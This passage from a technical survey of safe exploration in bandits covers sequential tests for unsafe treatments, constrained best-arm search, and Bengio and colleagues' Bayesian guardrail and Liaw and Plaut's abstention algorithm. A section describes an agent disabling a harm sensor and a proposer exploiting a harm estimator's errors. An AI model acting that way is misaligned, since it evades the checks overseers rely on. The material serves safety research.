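With a cap above zero, a single injury proves little, and Castellano and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test, a method due to Abraham Wald. The test compares two explanations of the data: that the arm's rate of damage is at the cap $\tau$, or that it is lower by a margin $\varepsilon$. After $k$ injuries in $n$ pulls, the likelihood ratio is

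$$\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau-\varepsilon}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau+\varepsilon}\right)^{n-k},$$

and the learner discards the arm once this reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of discarding an arm whose rate is at or below $\tau-\varepsilon$.

For the hospital, take $\tau = 0.10$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The ratio then doubles with every injury and shrinks by a factor of 0.947 with every patient who is not injured. The hospital discards the treatment when the ratio reaches 20. Suppose patients 2, 5, 6, 9 and 12 on treatment B suffer liver damage.

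| Patients on B so far | Injuries | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 12.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 21.9 |

The hospital discards B after the twelfth patient, an unlucky run for a treatment that injures one patient in five. On average, the test would take about 35 patients, and seven of them would be injured.

Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of pulls of any unsafe arm by $1 + \ln(1/\alpha)/d(\tau, \tau-\varepsilon)$, which is about 146 here. The bound holds for any run length and any rule for choosing among the remaining arms. The hospital can therefore run the test alongside an ordinary algorithm that looks for the highest recovery rate. But the hospital must keep giving each remaining arm some minimum chance of selection to find every unsafe arm in finite expected time.

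The limit is possible because a discarded arm never comes back, even if discarding it was a mistake. Treatment A, with an injury rate of 0.04, has at most a 5% chance of being discarded. D has a rate of 0.08, which is within the cap but above the lower rate of 0.05, so the test gives no such guarantee for it. The ratio rises on average when the injury rate is above about 7.2%, so the hospital would be certain to discard D, its best permitted treatment, eventually, after more than 500 patients on average.

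With a margin of 0.02, the test would keep D with a probability of at least 95%. It would then need about 115 patients on average to discard B, rather than 35, and the bound for any unsafe arm would rise from 146 to about 1,180. Because the hospital doesn't know D's true rate, it has to choose the margin by deciding in advance how many extra injuries it would accept to avoid discarding a treatment that is only just safe.

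*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) considers actions that, like the rover's slide into the hollow, are unsafe only because they can lead to a dead end, a state in which every option is unsafe. The difficulty of ruling out such an action equals the difficulty of recognising the dead end divided by the probability of reaching it. If 400 observations are enough to recognise the dead end and the action leads there one time in 20, ruling out the action takes about 8,000 tries. The paper shows that no algorithm can avoid the added difficulty that these rare outcomes create.

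### When only the recommendation must be safe

In some problems the learner may test any action, as long as its final answer is safe. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) looks for the best prompt (the instructions given to a language model) that also meets a threshold on a second measure. It defines "deceiver arms" as arms that fail the threshold but do better on the main objective than the best acceptable arm. Treatment B is a deceiver arm. Trying a bad prompt on test data uses some of the testing budget but probably harms nobody, so the learner can test deceivers as long as it doesn't recommend one.

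*Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to identify the best permitted answer when the learner knows the constraints, and notes that this answer may be a mixture of several arms. Unknown constraints make the problem harder, because the best mixture then depends on numbers that no finite trial can measure exactly. At the hospital, the best lottery gives B to 16.7% of patients and D to the rest. If D's rate of liver damage were 0.081 rather than 0.080, B's share would be 16.0%.

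Das and colleagues prove that exact identification is statistically unstable in this sense, and instead look for a safe policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They derive lower bounds on the number of samples this takes. Their algorithm, PRUNE, estimates the rewards and costs, uses the lower bounds to decide what to sample next, and stops when it can recommend a policy with the required confidence. The number of samples it uses matches the lower bounds as the permitted probability of error goes to zero. The safety requirement applies to the recommended policy, and they mention no limit on unsafe pulls during the search in their summary of the results.

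In *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, Das and Basu (2024) let the learner test any arm but require its final recommendation to be safe. The learner starts by playing every arm once, including the unsafe ones. Their two algorithms, LATS and LAGEX, then sample from a set of lotteries large enough to contain every safe one with high probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the recommendation is safe and close to the best.

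Das and Basu also bound the number of violations during the search, but the bound grows in proportion to the search's length, so it allows a violation in every round. In their experiments, LAGEX often had the fewest violations, while LATS was sometimes no better than sampling all arms equally. These counts are based on whether the lottery from which the learner draws its arm is safe, so a round can count as safe even when the arm drawn is unsafe.

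A drug trial needs more protection than this, because the people who receive treatments during the search are patients too. *SHPRR* (2026) offers intermediate protection by requiring the learner to find the best arm while keeping its regret during testing within a fixed budget. This limits total losses but does not make each test safe.

### How many violations are too many

A logarithmic number of violations is easiest to accept when the run is long and each harm is small and reversible. If B were an app notification that annoyed too many customers, 311 bad messages in a million would hardly matter. In a trial with 1,000 patients, the main term of the same bound allows 156 pulls of B, or about one patient in six. Treating more patients later would lower that proportion but would not help those 156.

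The bound on unsafe pulls is much larger when an action's risk is close to the safety limit. Chen and colleagues tested their algorithms on data from a trial of an arthritis drug at five doses, with a cap of 0.21 on the infection rate. Two doses were unsafe, and the main term of the bound was $81 \ln T$, or about 560 unsafe pulls for 1,000 patients. Choosing doses at random would give an unsafe one to only 400 patients on average. The algorithms did much better than the bound over 50,000 simulated patients, but few trials are nearly that large.

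With the infection rate capped at 0.20, a third dose would have exceeded the cap by 0.009. Chen and colleagues estimate that the learner would need about 100,000 patients before it gave that dose to fewer than a third of them. They therefore prefer to measure the size of the violation in each round rather than count violations, since an excess of 0.009 adds very little to the total. This is reasonable if an infection rate of 0.209 is almost as acceptable as 0.20, but it would not satisfy a regulator who treats the cap as a strict limit.

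The learner must also find out about harm quickly, because both methods update after every pull. If liver damage took a month to appear and the hospital treated five patients a day, about 150 people would receive treatment before the first result could affect later treatment choices.

Neither kind of limit protects much against irreparable harm. If each unsafe pull had a 1% chance of causing such harm, the 35 pulls that the ratio test takes on average to discard B would carry a 30% chance of it, and 156 pulls would carry a 79% chance.

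## Harm when the reward is too high

In most of the models so far, a high reward is harmless in itself. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a bandit that explodes and ends the run when a single reward exceeds a threshold $E$. They use it to represent cases in which "the user's utility to be maximized, e.g., profits, conflicts with safety". For example, a factory might earn more the harder it runs its machines, until one breaks.

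When safety means keeping the reward above a floor, as in SEGE, the learner can pursue reward and safety together. In the exploding bandit the two goals conflict, because the learner moves towards the dangerous arms as it learns more about the rewards. When the harm is separate from the reward, such as liver damage from a drug, the goals conflict only if more effective drugs are also more toxic.

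### The exploding bandit

Each of the ten arms has ten binary features. At the start of each episode, the simulation draws the features at random and shows them to the learner. It also draws a hidden vector $v^*$ of ten zeros and ones that determines which features count. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features that count, and each reward is this mean plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds. Since the arms share features, pulling one gives information about others, as in the linear models.

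The threshold $E$ is about 4.1, which is the mean reward of the best of the ten arms, averaged over random problems. The table shows what would happen to a learner that played the same arm until the episode ended.

| Mean reward of the arm | Chance of explosion per round | Chance of explosion within 25 rounds | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 25 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 36% | 41 |
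| 3 | 14% | 97% | 22 |
| 4 | 46% | almost 100% | 9 |
| 5 | 82% | almost 100% | 6 |

An arm with a mean of 2 earns the most over an episode, because the learner loses all later rewards after an explosion. But the learner in the experiment considers only the current round's reward. It draws an arm with probability proportional to $e^{r/2}$, where $r$ is the learner's estimate of that arm's reward, so it is 2.7 times as likely to draw an arm with an estimate of 4 as one with an estimate of 2.

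A separate algorithm, the guardrail, checks every arm before each draw and forbids those whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit $C$. With this noise, setting $C = 0.1$ amounts to forbidding arms whose mean reward exceeds about 2.8.

### An average or the worst case

The guardrail is not given $v^*$, so it has to account for all 1,024 possible vectors. Bengio and colleagues call each possible explanation of the data a theory. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability by giving more weight to theories that predicted the data well.

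The obvious estimate of an action's risk, the average of the theories' predictions weighted by their posteriors, can be too low. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people who hold equally plausible theories, one of which is correct. Averaging works like a vote, so the member who is right may be outvoted. Relying on the highest risk that any member predicts is safe, because it can't be lower than the correct member's prediction. However, if the committee includes every conceivable theory, this rule will forbid almost everything.

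Their compromise is to take the worst case over only the more plausible theories. List the theories from most to least probable, with posteriors $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, and keep the $n$th theory if

$$p_n \ge \alpha\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The guardrail rejects an action if any kept theory gives it a harm probability above $C$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ keeps only the most probable theory, and smaller values keep more theories and make the guardrail more cautious.

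Suppose there are three theories, which disagree about how dangerous a particular action is.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior needed for $\alpha = 0.2$ | Posterior needed for $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.12 (kept) | 0.03 (kept) |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.18 (kept) | 0.045 (kept) |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 (dropped) | 0.05 (kept) |

The posterior average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.062. The three rules therefore give different answers:

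| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Limit $C = 0.05$ | Limit $C = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst kept theory, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.02 | permits | permits |
| Posterior average | 0.062 | rejects | permits |
| Worst kept theory, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.50 | rejects | rejects |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst-case rule is less cautious than the average. It leaves out the third theory, which has a one in ten chance of being true and, if true, gives the action an even chance of causing harm. Taking the worst case protects the learner only if $\alpha$ is small enough to keep the true theory on the list.

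### Why the true theory stays on the list

Write $i^*$ for the true theory, $P(i^*)$ for its prior probability and $P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t})$ for its posterior after $t$ rounds of data. Proposition 4.4 states that if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail keeps the true theory in every round. Proposition 4.5 follows directly. Under the same condition, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

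$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \text{ kept}} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

for every action in every round.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior, $W_t = 1/P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t})$. By Bayes' rule, an observation $z$ multiplies $W_t$ by

$$\frac{\sum_j p_j P_j(z)}{P_{i^*}(z)},$$

where $P_j(z)$ is the probability that theory $j$ gave to $z$, and $p_j$ is the posterior of theory $j$ before the observation. The data come from the true theory, so to average this factor we weight each $z$ by $P_{i^*}(z)$. That cancels the denominator and leaves $\sum_j p_j \sum_z P_j(z)$, which is at most 1. On average, therefore, $W_t$ never rises.

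A positive quantity of this kind has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value, by Ville's inequality (1939). Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price that never rises on average. If the chance of the price reaching 20 times its starting value were more than one in 20, investors could make an expected profit by buying at the start and selling at that point.

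So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, which is greater than $\alpha$. The sum in the rule for keeping theories is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ stays on the list.

This result holds however the learner chooses its actions, and it doesn't require a known-safe arm or a smooth reward function. It does require the true theory to have a positive prior, and the smaller that prior is, the smaller $\alpha$ must be. If the three theories in the example had equal priors, $\alpha = 0.05$ would keep the true one throughout the run with a probability of at least 85%, but $\alpha = 0.2$ would guarantee a probability of only 40%. In the exploding bandit, every theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee if $\alpha$ is above about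 0.001.

The bound also applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would together have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 5% would require a limit $C$ of about 0.002.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It takes its harm estimate from the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. In the example, the products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.05, so the rule uses the third theory's estimate of 0.50. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can match its product only by predicting at least as much harm. However, the result doesn't give the amount of data needed. A bandit learner's observations also don't come from a fixed distribution, because its choices depend on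 earlier results.

### Four guardrails

The experiment compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes for different values of $C$. One uses $v^*$ and serves as a benchmark. The other three use the posterior average, the worst of the kept theories, and the simpler rule.

The benchmark had almost no explosions when $C$ was small, but many at $C = 0.1$. At that limit, even a guardrail with perfect knowledge permits arms with a mean of 2, which explode in 36% of episodes if the learner keeps playing them. The posterior average had no explosions for small $C$ but frequent ones for larger $C$, and it generally earned less than the benchmark.

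The results for the worst-case rule depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Up to a point the extra risk increased reward, but at $C = 0.1$ and high $\alpha$ so many episodes ended early that reward began to fall. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost everything, even at the larger limits, so explosions were rare and reward was low. At intermediate values it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler rule was about as cautious as the worst-case rule with a low $\alpha$.

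The start of an episode shows why the guarantee is so restrictive. Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories are equally probable, and the worst-case rule keeps only the first $1/\alpha$ theories. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps 20, chosen arbitrarily. With $\alpha$ below 1/1,024, it keeps them all, including the theory that every feature counts. Under that theory, an arm with three or more features has at least a 14% chance of exploding, so the guardrail rejects it at $C = 0.1$. In about 57% of episodes, all ten arms have at least three features, so the learner never pulls an arm.

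When the guardrail rejects every arm, the episode ends, so stopping is the known-safe action. A guardrail that always stopped would prevent every explosion but earn nothing. This setup would be a poor model of a car on a motorway or a patient who needs treatment, where doing nothing may also cause harm.

The comparison also favours averaging because the simulation draws $v^*$ from the same distribution that the guardrails use as their prior. As a result, about 6% of the actions to which the posterior average assigns a 6% risk explode. With a badly chosen prior, this match between predicted and actual risk would no longer hold, but the worst-case bound would still be valid if $\alpha$ were small enough given the prior probability of the true theory.

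*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. It uses a "trap bandit" whose world is either safe or risky, and its worst-case learner assigns no single probability to the two possibilities. When the prior wrongly made the world look mostly safe, ordinary Bayesian learners kept pulling the trapped arm because of its high reward, and often suffered a catastrophe. The worst-case learner had substantially higher regret than the Bayesian learners when the world really was fairly safe. The worst-case learner's method differs from keeping theories above a cut-off, but the trade-off is similar.

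### The most dangerous actions look safer than they are

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For this test, the learner chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate matched or exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees.

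However, this success came from the less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 0.5 and $\alpha$ was large, the estimate was usually too low, probably because the average arm has a mean reward of only 2.5, while one that explodes half the time has a mean of about 4. Until enough data shows that an arm is unusual, the most probable theories tend to place it closer to the average, which makes harmless arms look more dangerous than they are and dangerous arms look less dangerous.

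A guardrail could thus overestimate risk in nine cases out of ten and still miss most of the actions it is meant to stop. The problem would probably be worse with a reward-seeking learner, which would choose the dangerous arms more often than the random learner in this test. A small enough $\alpha$ prevents this, since Proposition 4.5 covers all actions at once, but it also makes the guardrail over-cautious, as in the main experiment.

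### Tampering with the record of harm

In the exploding bandit, the learner cannot miss an explosion. In other settings, it usually finds out about harm through a record, such as a sensor reading or a hospital's injury reports, and its actions may affect that record. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which the data on harm show when harm has occurred, and another in which they show when the record indicates harm.

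As long as the record is accurate, the "occurred" and "recorded" theories predict the same data, so evidence cannot change their relative probabilities. Their predictions differ for an action that would disable the sensor and then do damage. Suppose the "occurred" theory has a posterior of 0.01 and gives this action a harm probability of 0.9, while the "recorded" theory has a posterior of 0.99 and gives it 0. The posterior-weighted average harm probability is 0.009, so a guardrail that uses it would permit the action at $C = 0.01$. The worst-case rule with $\alpha = 0.005$ keeps both theories and so rejects the action.

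This protection may work only once. If the learner disabled the sensor and caused damage, the record would show no harm. The "occurred" theory gave that result a probability of only 0.1, so its posterior would drop to about 0.001 and the guardrail would discard it. The guardrail would then treat later tampering as harmless. Bengio and colleagues therefore claim only that a system could try to avoid a first instance of tampering. This requires a small enough $\alpha$ and a true theory that counts tampering as harm.

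### From the bound to a working guardrail

Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as the first open problem. Some simple theories treat harmless actions as harmful and remain consistent with any amount of data, and there is no bound yet on how much reward the agent loses as a result. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes up this idea with a pessimistic learner that explores by following trusted mentors.

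The problem gets worse as theories become more complex. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) favours a prior that gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. Under one common version, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about $2^{-100}$. A 95% guarantee for that theory would require $\alpha$ to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. This could leave a huge number of theories on the list, and a single alarming one can block an action.

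Computation is another obstacle. The experiment can check all 1,024 theories exactly, but a realistic guardrail would have to estimate posteriors, probably with a neural network, and search before every action for the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk of harm. Bengio and colleagues expect the list of kept theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. A complete theory of the world may also be too large to work with, so they propose looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, such as people's accounts of what might go wrong.

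Bengio adds in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the estimates can approach the true posteriors with more computing power alone. But the true posterior may still be very uncertain about an action that nobody has tried.

Estimating harm raises two further problems. First, someone has to translate the safety requirement from ordinary language into probabilistic terms, and the paper proposes using a distribution over possible interpretations. Second, a neural network that estimates harm will make mistakes. The system that proposes actions may learn to exploit them by proposing harmful actions that the network wrongly rates as safe and therefore allows.

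*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail for a system that answers questions. The guardrail uses a single posterior, instead of the most alarming kept theory, to predict the odds of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It blocks the release if releasing the answer would increase the odds too much. People can specify the harm in ordinary language, and the posterior is meant to cover different readings of that description. A safety margin allows for errors in the estimates.

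The proposal assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, so cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. It also doesn't specify how the risks of separate answers combine. If each of 50 answers raised the odds of harm by 10% and the effects compounded, a 0.1% risk would grow to more than 10%, even though a guardrail that allowed increases of up to 11% per answer would have passed every one.

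## Abstaining when a single loss can be unlimited

In Bengio and colleagues' bandit, a learner that sets off an explosion loses the rest of a short episode. In Liaw and Plaut's model, a single bad action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The learner has no mentor to consult and only two actions. One is to do nothing, which is always available and known to be safe.

### The model

In each round $t$, the learner sees an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation. It can abstain and receive a reward of 0, or commit, which means running a pretrained task policy. For a self-driving car, the input might describe the road and the weather, and abstaining might mean staying parked.

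Committing has a mean reward $r(x_t)$, which is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The learner observes this reward, with some noise, only if it commits. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang, Jin and Tan, 2024) studies an easier case, in which the learner abstains for a fixed penalty and still sees the outcome. Similarly, the sponsor of a drug trial can buy insurance to protect its budget, but the patient takes the drug whether or not the sponsor is insured.

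Write $y_t = 1$ if the learner commits and $y_t = 0$ if it abstains. Regret is then

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\max\{0,\, r(x_t)\} - y_t\, r(x_t)\right).$$

A needless abstention costs at most 1, while a bad commit can cost any amount.

The model makes three main assumptions:

- **Committing pays at a reference input.** The input 0 stands for the situation the policy was trained for, and $r(0) > 0$. Without this, the policy might be harmful everywhere, and the learner would have no reason to try it.
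- **Rewards are Lipschitz.** The mean reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Since it is positive at 0, it must be above $-L\|x\|$ at $x$, so the distance from 0 limits how bad a commit can be.
- **Inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.** The learner doesn't know the distribution, but its being fixed means that very distant inputs can't become more common as the run goes on.

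The noise must also have thin tails, so extreme losses come from unfamiliar inputs rather than bad luck on familiar ones. The model is a poor fit for a policy that drives well on an ordinary road but has a fatal accident there once in 100,000 trips.

Suppose the input is a single number, the reward at 0 is 0.5, and $L = 1$. The mean reward at $x$ is then at least $0.5 - |x|$ and at most the smaller of $0.5 + |x|$ and 1.

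| Input | Lowest possible mean reward | Highest possible mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −999.5 | 1 |

Committing within 0.5 of the reference input is certain to be harmless on average. Farther away, committing may lead to a loss, and the possible loss grows with distance while the possible gain does not. A learner that never committed beyond 0.5 would be safe, but it could miss a policy that works well everywhere.

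### Why the learner must look before it commits

Liaw and Plaut's first theorem is about learners that always commit in the first round, whatever the input. If the average distance of the inputs from 0 is infinite, some reward function gives every such learner infinite expected regret. The proof uses $r(x) = 1 - L\|x\|$. Abstaining would earn 0, so the expected regret of the first commit is at least $L$ times the average distance, minus 1.

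The average distance of inputs from the centre can be infinite even when the typical input is close to it. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. In its standard form, half of all inputs lie within 1 of the centre. Inputs up to a distance of 1,000 contribute 4.4 to the average distance, inputs up to a million contribute 8.8, and the total grows without limit as the distance increases.

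This is a problem for UCB1 and other optimistic algorithms, which start by trying every arm. Liaw and Plaut add that waiting a fixed number of rounds or committing with some fixed probability doesn't help a learner that ignores how unfamiliar the input is. But the theorem depends on heavy tails. If the inputs followed a normal distribution with variance 5 and $L$ were 1, the same careless first commit would lose only about 1 on average.

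The second theorem uses a version of the two-worlds argument to show a limit on what caution can achieve. Every input is at distance $T$ from 0. Committing always earns 1 in the first world and $1 - L\|x\|$ in the second.

With $L = 1$ and $T = 1,000$ rounds, a learner that never commits has regret 1,000 in the first world, and one that commits even once has regret at least 999 in the second. If a fair coin toss decides the world, every learner's expected regret is at least 499.5. The same calculation for other values of $T$ gives a lower bound that grows linearly with $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

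The distance has to grow with the number of rounds for this to work. If the inputs stayed at distance 1,000 and the run lasted a million rounds, the learner could commit once, lose 999, and still have nearly all of the possible reward left to earn.

### The algorithm

Before the first round, the algorithm fixes a trusted region containing every input within $\ln T$ of the reference input. It divides this region into cubes, called bins, with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$. It then handles each input as follows:

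1. If the input lies outside the trusted region, it abstains.
2. If the input lies in a bin where the evidence already shows harm, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it commits and adds the observed reward to that bin's average.

The evidence shows harm once

$$\hat\mu + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0, \qquad \gamma(k) = \sqrt{\frac{(nL^2w^2 + \sigma^2)\ln(2T^4)}{c\,k}} .$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average reward from $k$ commits in the bin, $\sigma$ measures the noise, and $c$ is a constant that can be ½. The term $\gamma(k)$ accounts for chance variation in the average, and the last term accounts for differences between inputs in the same bin. Once the algorithm stops committing in a bin, it never starts again, because it gets no new data from that bin.

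The left-hand side is an upper confidence bound, so inside the trusted region the learner is optimistic and commits until it has evidence against doing so. SafeOpt, by contrast, needs evidence of safety before it tries anything new. The learner's only advance caution is that it does not commit outside the trusted region.

The radius is 6.9 for a run of 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. It stays the same throughout a run, however good the results are. If the learner doesn't know the horizon, it can restart with double the horizon each time the current one runs out, which adds 0.69 to the radius. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results near the edge could justify expanding the region, but their algorithm doesn't do this.

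The example continues with 1,000 rounds, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and bins 0.1 wide. We assume the policy is as bad as smoothness allows, with $r(x) = 0.5 - |x|$. The table gives the number of commits before the algorithm stops if each bin's observed average matches its true mean.

| Bin | Mean reward | Commits before stopping | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.25 | never stops | none |
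| 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.05 | never stops | 0.05 per commit |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | −0.55 | 283 | 156 |
| 2.0 to 2.1 | −1.55 | 28 | 43 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | −3.55 | 5 | 18 |
| 6.9 to 7.0 | −6.45 | 2 | 13 |
| beyond 7.0 | below −6.5 | 0 | none |

The more harmful a bin is, the sooner the algorithm stops using it. But 1,000 rounds are too few for most of this learning. With Cauchy inputs, the bin from 2.0 to 2.1 would receive about six inputs but needs 28. By a rough calculation, the algorithm would lose about 850 over the run, compared with 77 for always abstaining, and would do better only in runs longer than about two million rounds.

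Exploring pays off much sooner if the policy generalises well. If the policy's reward rises from 0.5 at the reference input to 1 as fast as smoothness allows and then stays there, the algorithm loses about 90 over 1,000 rounds, all from inputs outside the region, compared with about 920 for always abstaining.

### The regret bound

Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of order

$$(L + \sigma^2)\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\, T^{(n+1)/(n+2)} + p\,T,$$

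where $p$ is the probability that an input is at least $\ln T$ from the reference input.

The first term covers commits inside the region. Ruling out a bin with mean reward $-\mu$ takes about $1/\mu^2$ commits at a loss of $\mu$ each, for a total loss of about $1/\mu$. The algorithm can detect harm only when $\mu$ is larger than about $w$, so this loss is at most about $1/w$ per bin. There are about $1/w^n$ bins, so their combined loss is about $1/w^{n+1}$, ignoring logarithms. Bins with mean rewards closer to zero may never be ruled out, and these lose up to about $w$ per round, or $wT$ in total. The two losses are equal when $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$, and each is then $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$.

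| Input dimensions | Power of $T$ | Value for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 316,000 |
| 100 | 101/102 | 873,000 |

Always abstaining can lose at most a million over the same run, so the advantage nearly vanishes in high dimensions. In one dimension, the logarithms also multiply the 10,000 by 191, and even ignoring other constants, the first term drops below $T$ only after about 24 million rounds. In ten dimensions, it would take about $10^{390}$ rounds.

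High dimensions also make it harder for the algorithm to learn from harm. With a million rounds and ten dimensions, the trusted region contains around $10^{17}$ bins. Unless the inputs cluster, almost all of them fall in bins without data, so the algorithm commits almost everywhere in the region. Liaw and Plaut note that it wastes information by learning about each bin separately, even though smoothness makes each result informative about neighbouring bins.

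The second term covers needless abstentions outside the region. For any fixed distribution, the share of inputs outside it shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, so regret always grows more slowly than $T$. The rate at which the share shrinks depends on the distribution's tails. With Cauchy inputs, the share is 9.2% for 1,000 rounds and still 4.6% for a million. If the user knows the tails are heavy, a radius that grows like a small power of $T$ eventually reduces this term faster, but it also allows larger losses inside the region.

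### Four simulated cases

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds with a one-dimensional input. Inputs came from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution, and the reward was either 1 everywhere or $1 - |x|$. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard version of UCB1 for Lipschitz rewards.

UCB1 did well in three of the four cases. It failed badly only when the inputs were Cauchy and the reward was $1 - |x|$, the one case where distant inputs are both common and harmful. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm did well in all four. The simulations therefore support the claim that caution matters when tails are heavy, but they don't show that this algorithm is better than other cautious ones. Liaw and Plaut say they found no risk-sensitive algorithm that would allow a fair comparison.

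They also write that their algorithm learned "without ever risking catastrophe". When the reward is $1 - |x|$, a commit at the edge of the region in the longest run gives a loss of about 12, so the claim is true only if a loss of that size is not a catastrophe.

### A low total can include a terrible round

The regret bound limits the expected total but does little to limit any one loss. Inside the region, a single commit can lose almost $L \ln T$. With $L = 1$, that is 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. The radius doesn't depend on $L$, so with $L = 100$ the same commits could lose 690 and 1,380.

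Whether a loss counts as irreparable in this model depends on the length of the run. A loss of 1,000 is ruinous over 1,000 rounds but minor over a million, whereas a fatal crash is equally serious however long the car was due to be on the road. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this dependence on run length and suggest that a model with inescapable states might represent catastrophe better.

A user who can never accept an expected loss above $H$ from a single commit could instead fix the radius at about $H/L$, regardless of the horizon. With $H = 5$, $L = 1$ and Cauchy inputs, the learner would then abstain on 12.6% of inputs forever. If the policy would have worked on those inputs, regret would grow linearly in $T$.

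### When doing nothing does harm

The model gives abstention a reward of 0 for every input. This is reasonable for a car still in its garage, but not for one already on a motorway, where abstaining could cause a crash. Because each input is independent of earlier choices, the model cannot represent a learner that gets into a dangerous situation and then abstains.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a policy that imitates an expert and can stop partway through a task when conditions differ from those in training. Stopped regret counts only the losses incurred before stopping, so a car that gives up control one second before a crash would score well. Switched regret assumes the expert takes over and counts losses over the whole trip, so a handover too late to prevent the crash counts against the policy. The paper proves bounds for both measures, but low switched regret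 protects passengers only if an expert is ready to drive.

In some tasks, quitting seems to reduce helpfulness only slightly. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 language models to quit simulated tasks when they were unsure about the risks. This raised safety scores by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

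In medicine, abstaining usually means giving the standard treatment. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deferring to a safe default or an expert. A hospital could fit this into Liaw and Plaut's model by measuring every reward relative to the standard treatment. It would then need to know how well that treatment works for each kind of patient, and giving the treatment to a patient it harms would still count as a reward of 0.

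### When the inputs change

If the inputs drift away from the reference input, the limit on the loss from a single commit still holds, because it depends only on distance and smoothness. But the learner becomes less useful, because it abstains more often as more inputs fall outside the trusted region. The second impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm can fully avoid this problem.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) relaxes the assumption about inputs by letting an adversary insert its own among the genuine ones. The learner predicts a yes-or-no label and can abstain on inserted inputs without penalty, but it can't tell which ones they are. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the adversary chooses its inputs in advance, the learner can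 keep both mistakes and needless abstentions to order $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ measures how complex the set of possible labelling rules is and $T$ is the number of rounds. With $d = 4$ and 10,000 rounds, that is about 200 of each, ignoring constants. However, every mistake counts equally, so the result offers little protection when one mistake could be fatal.

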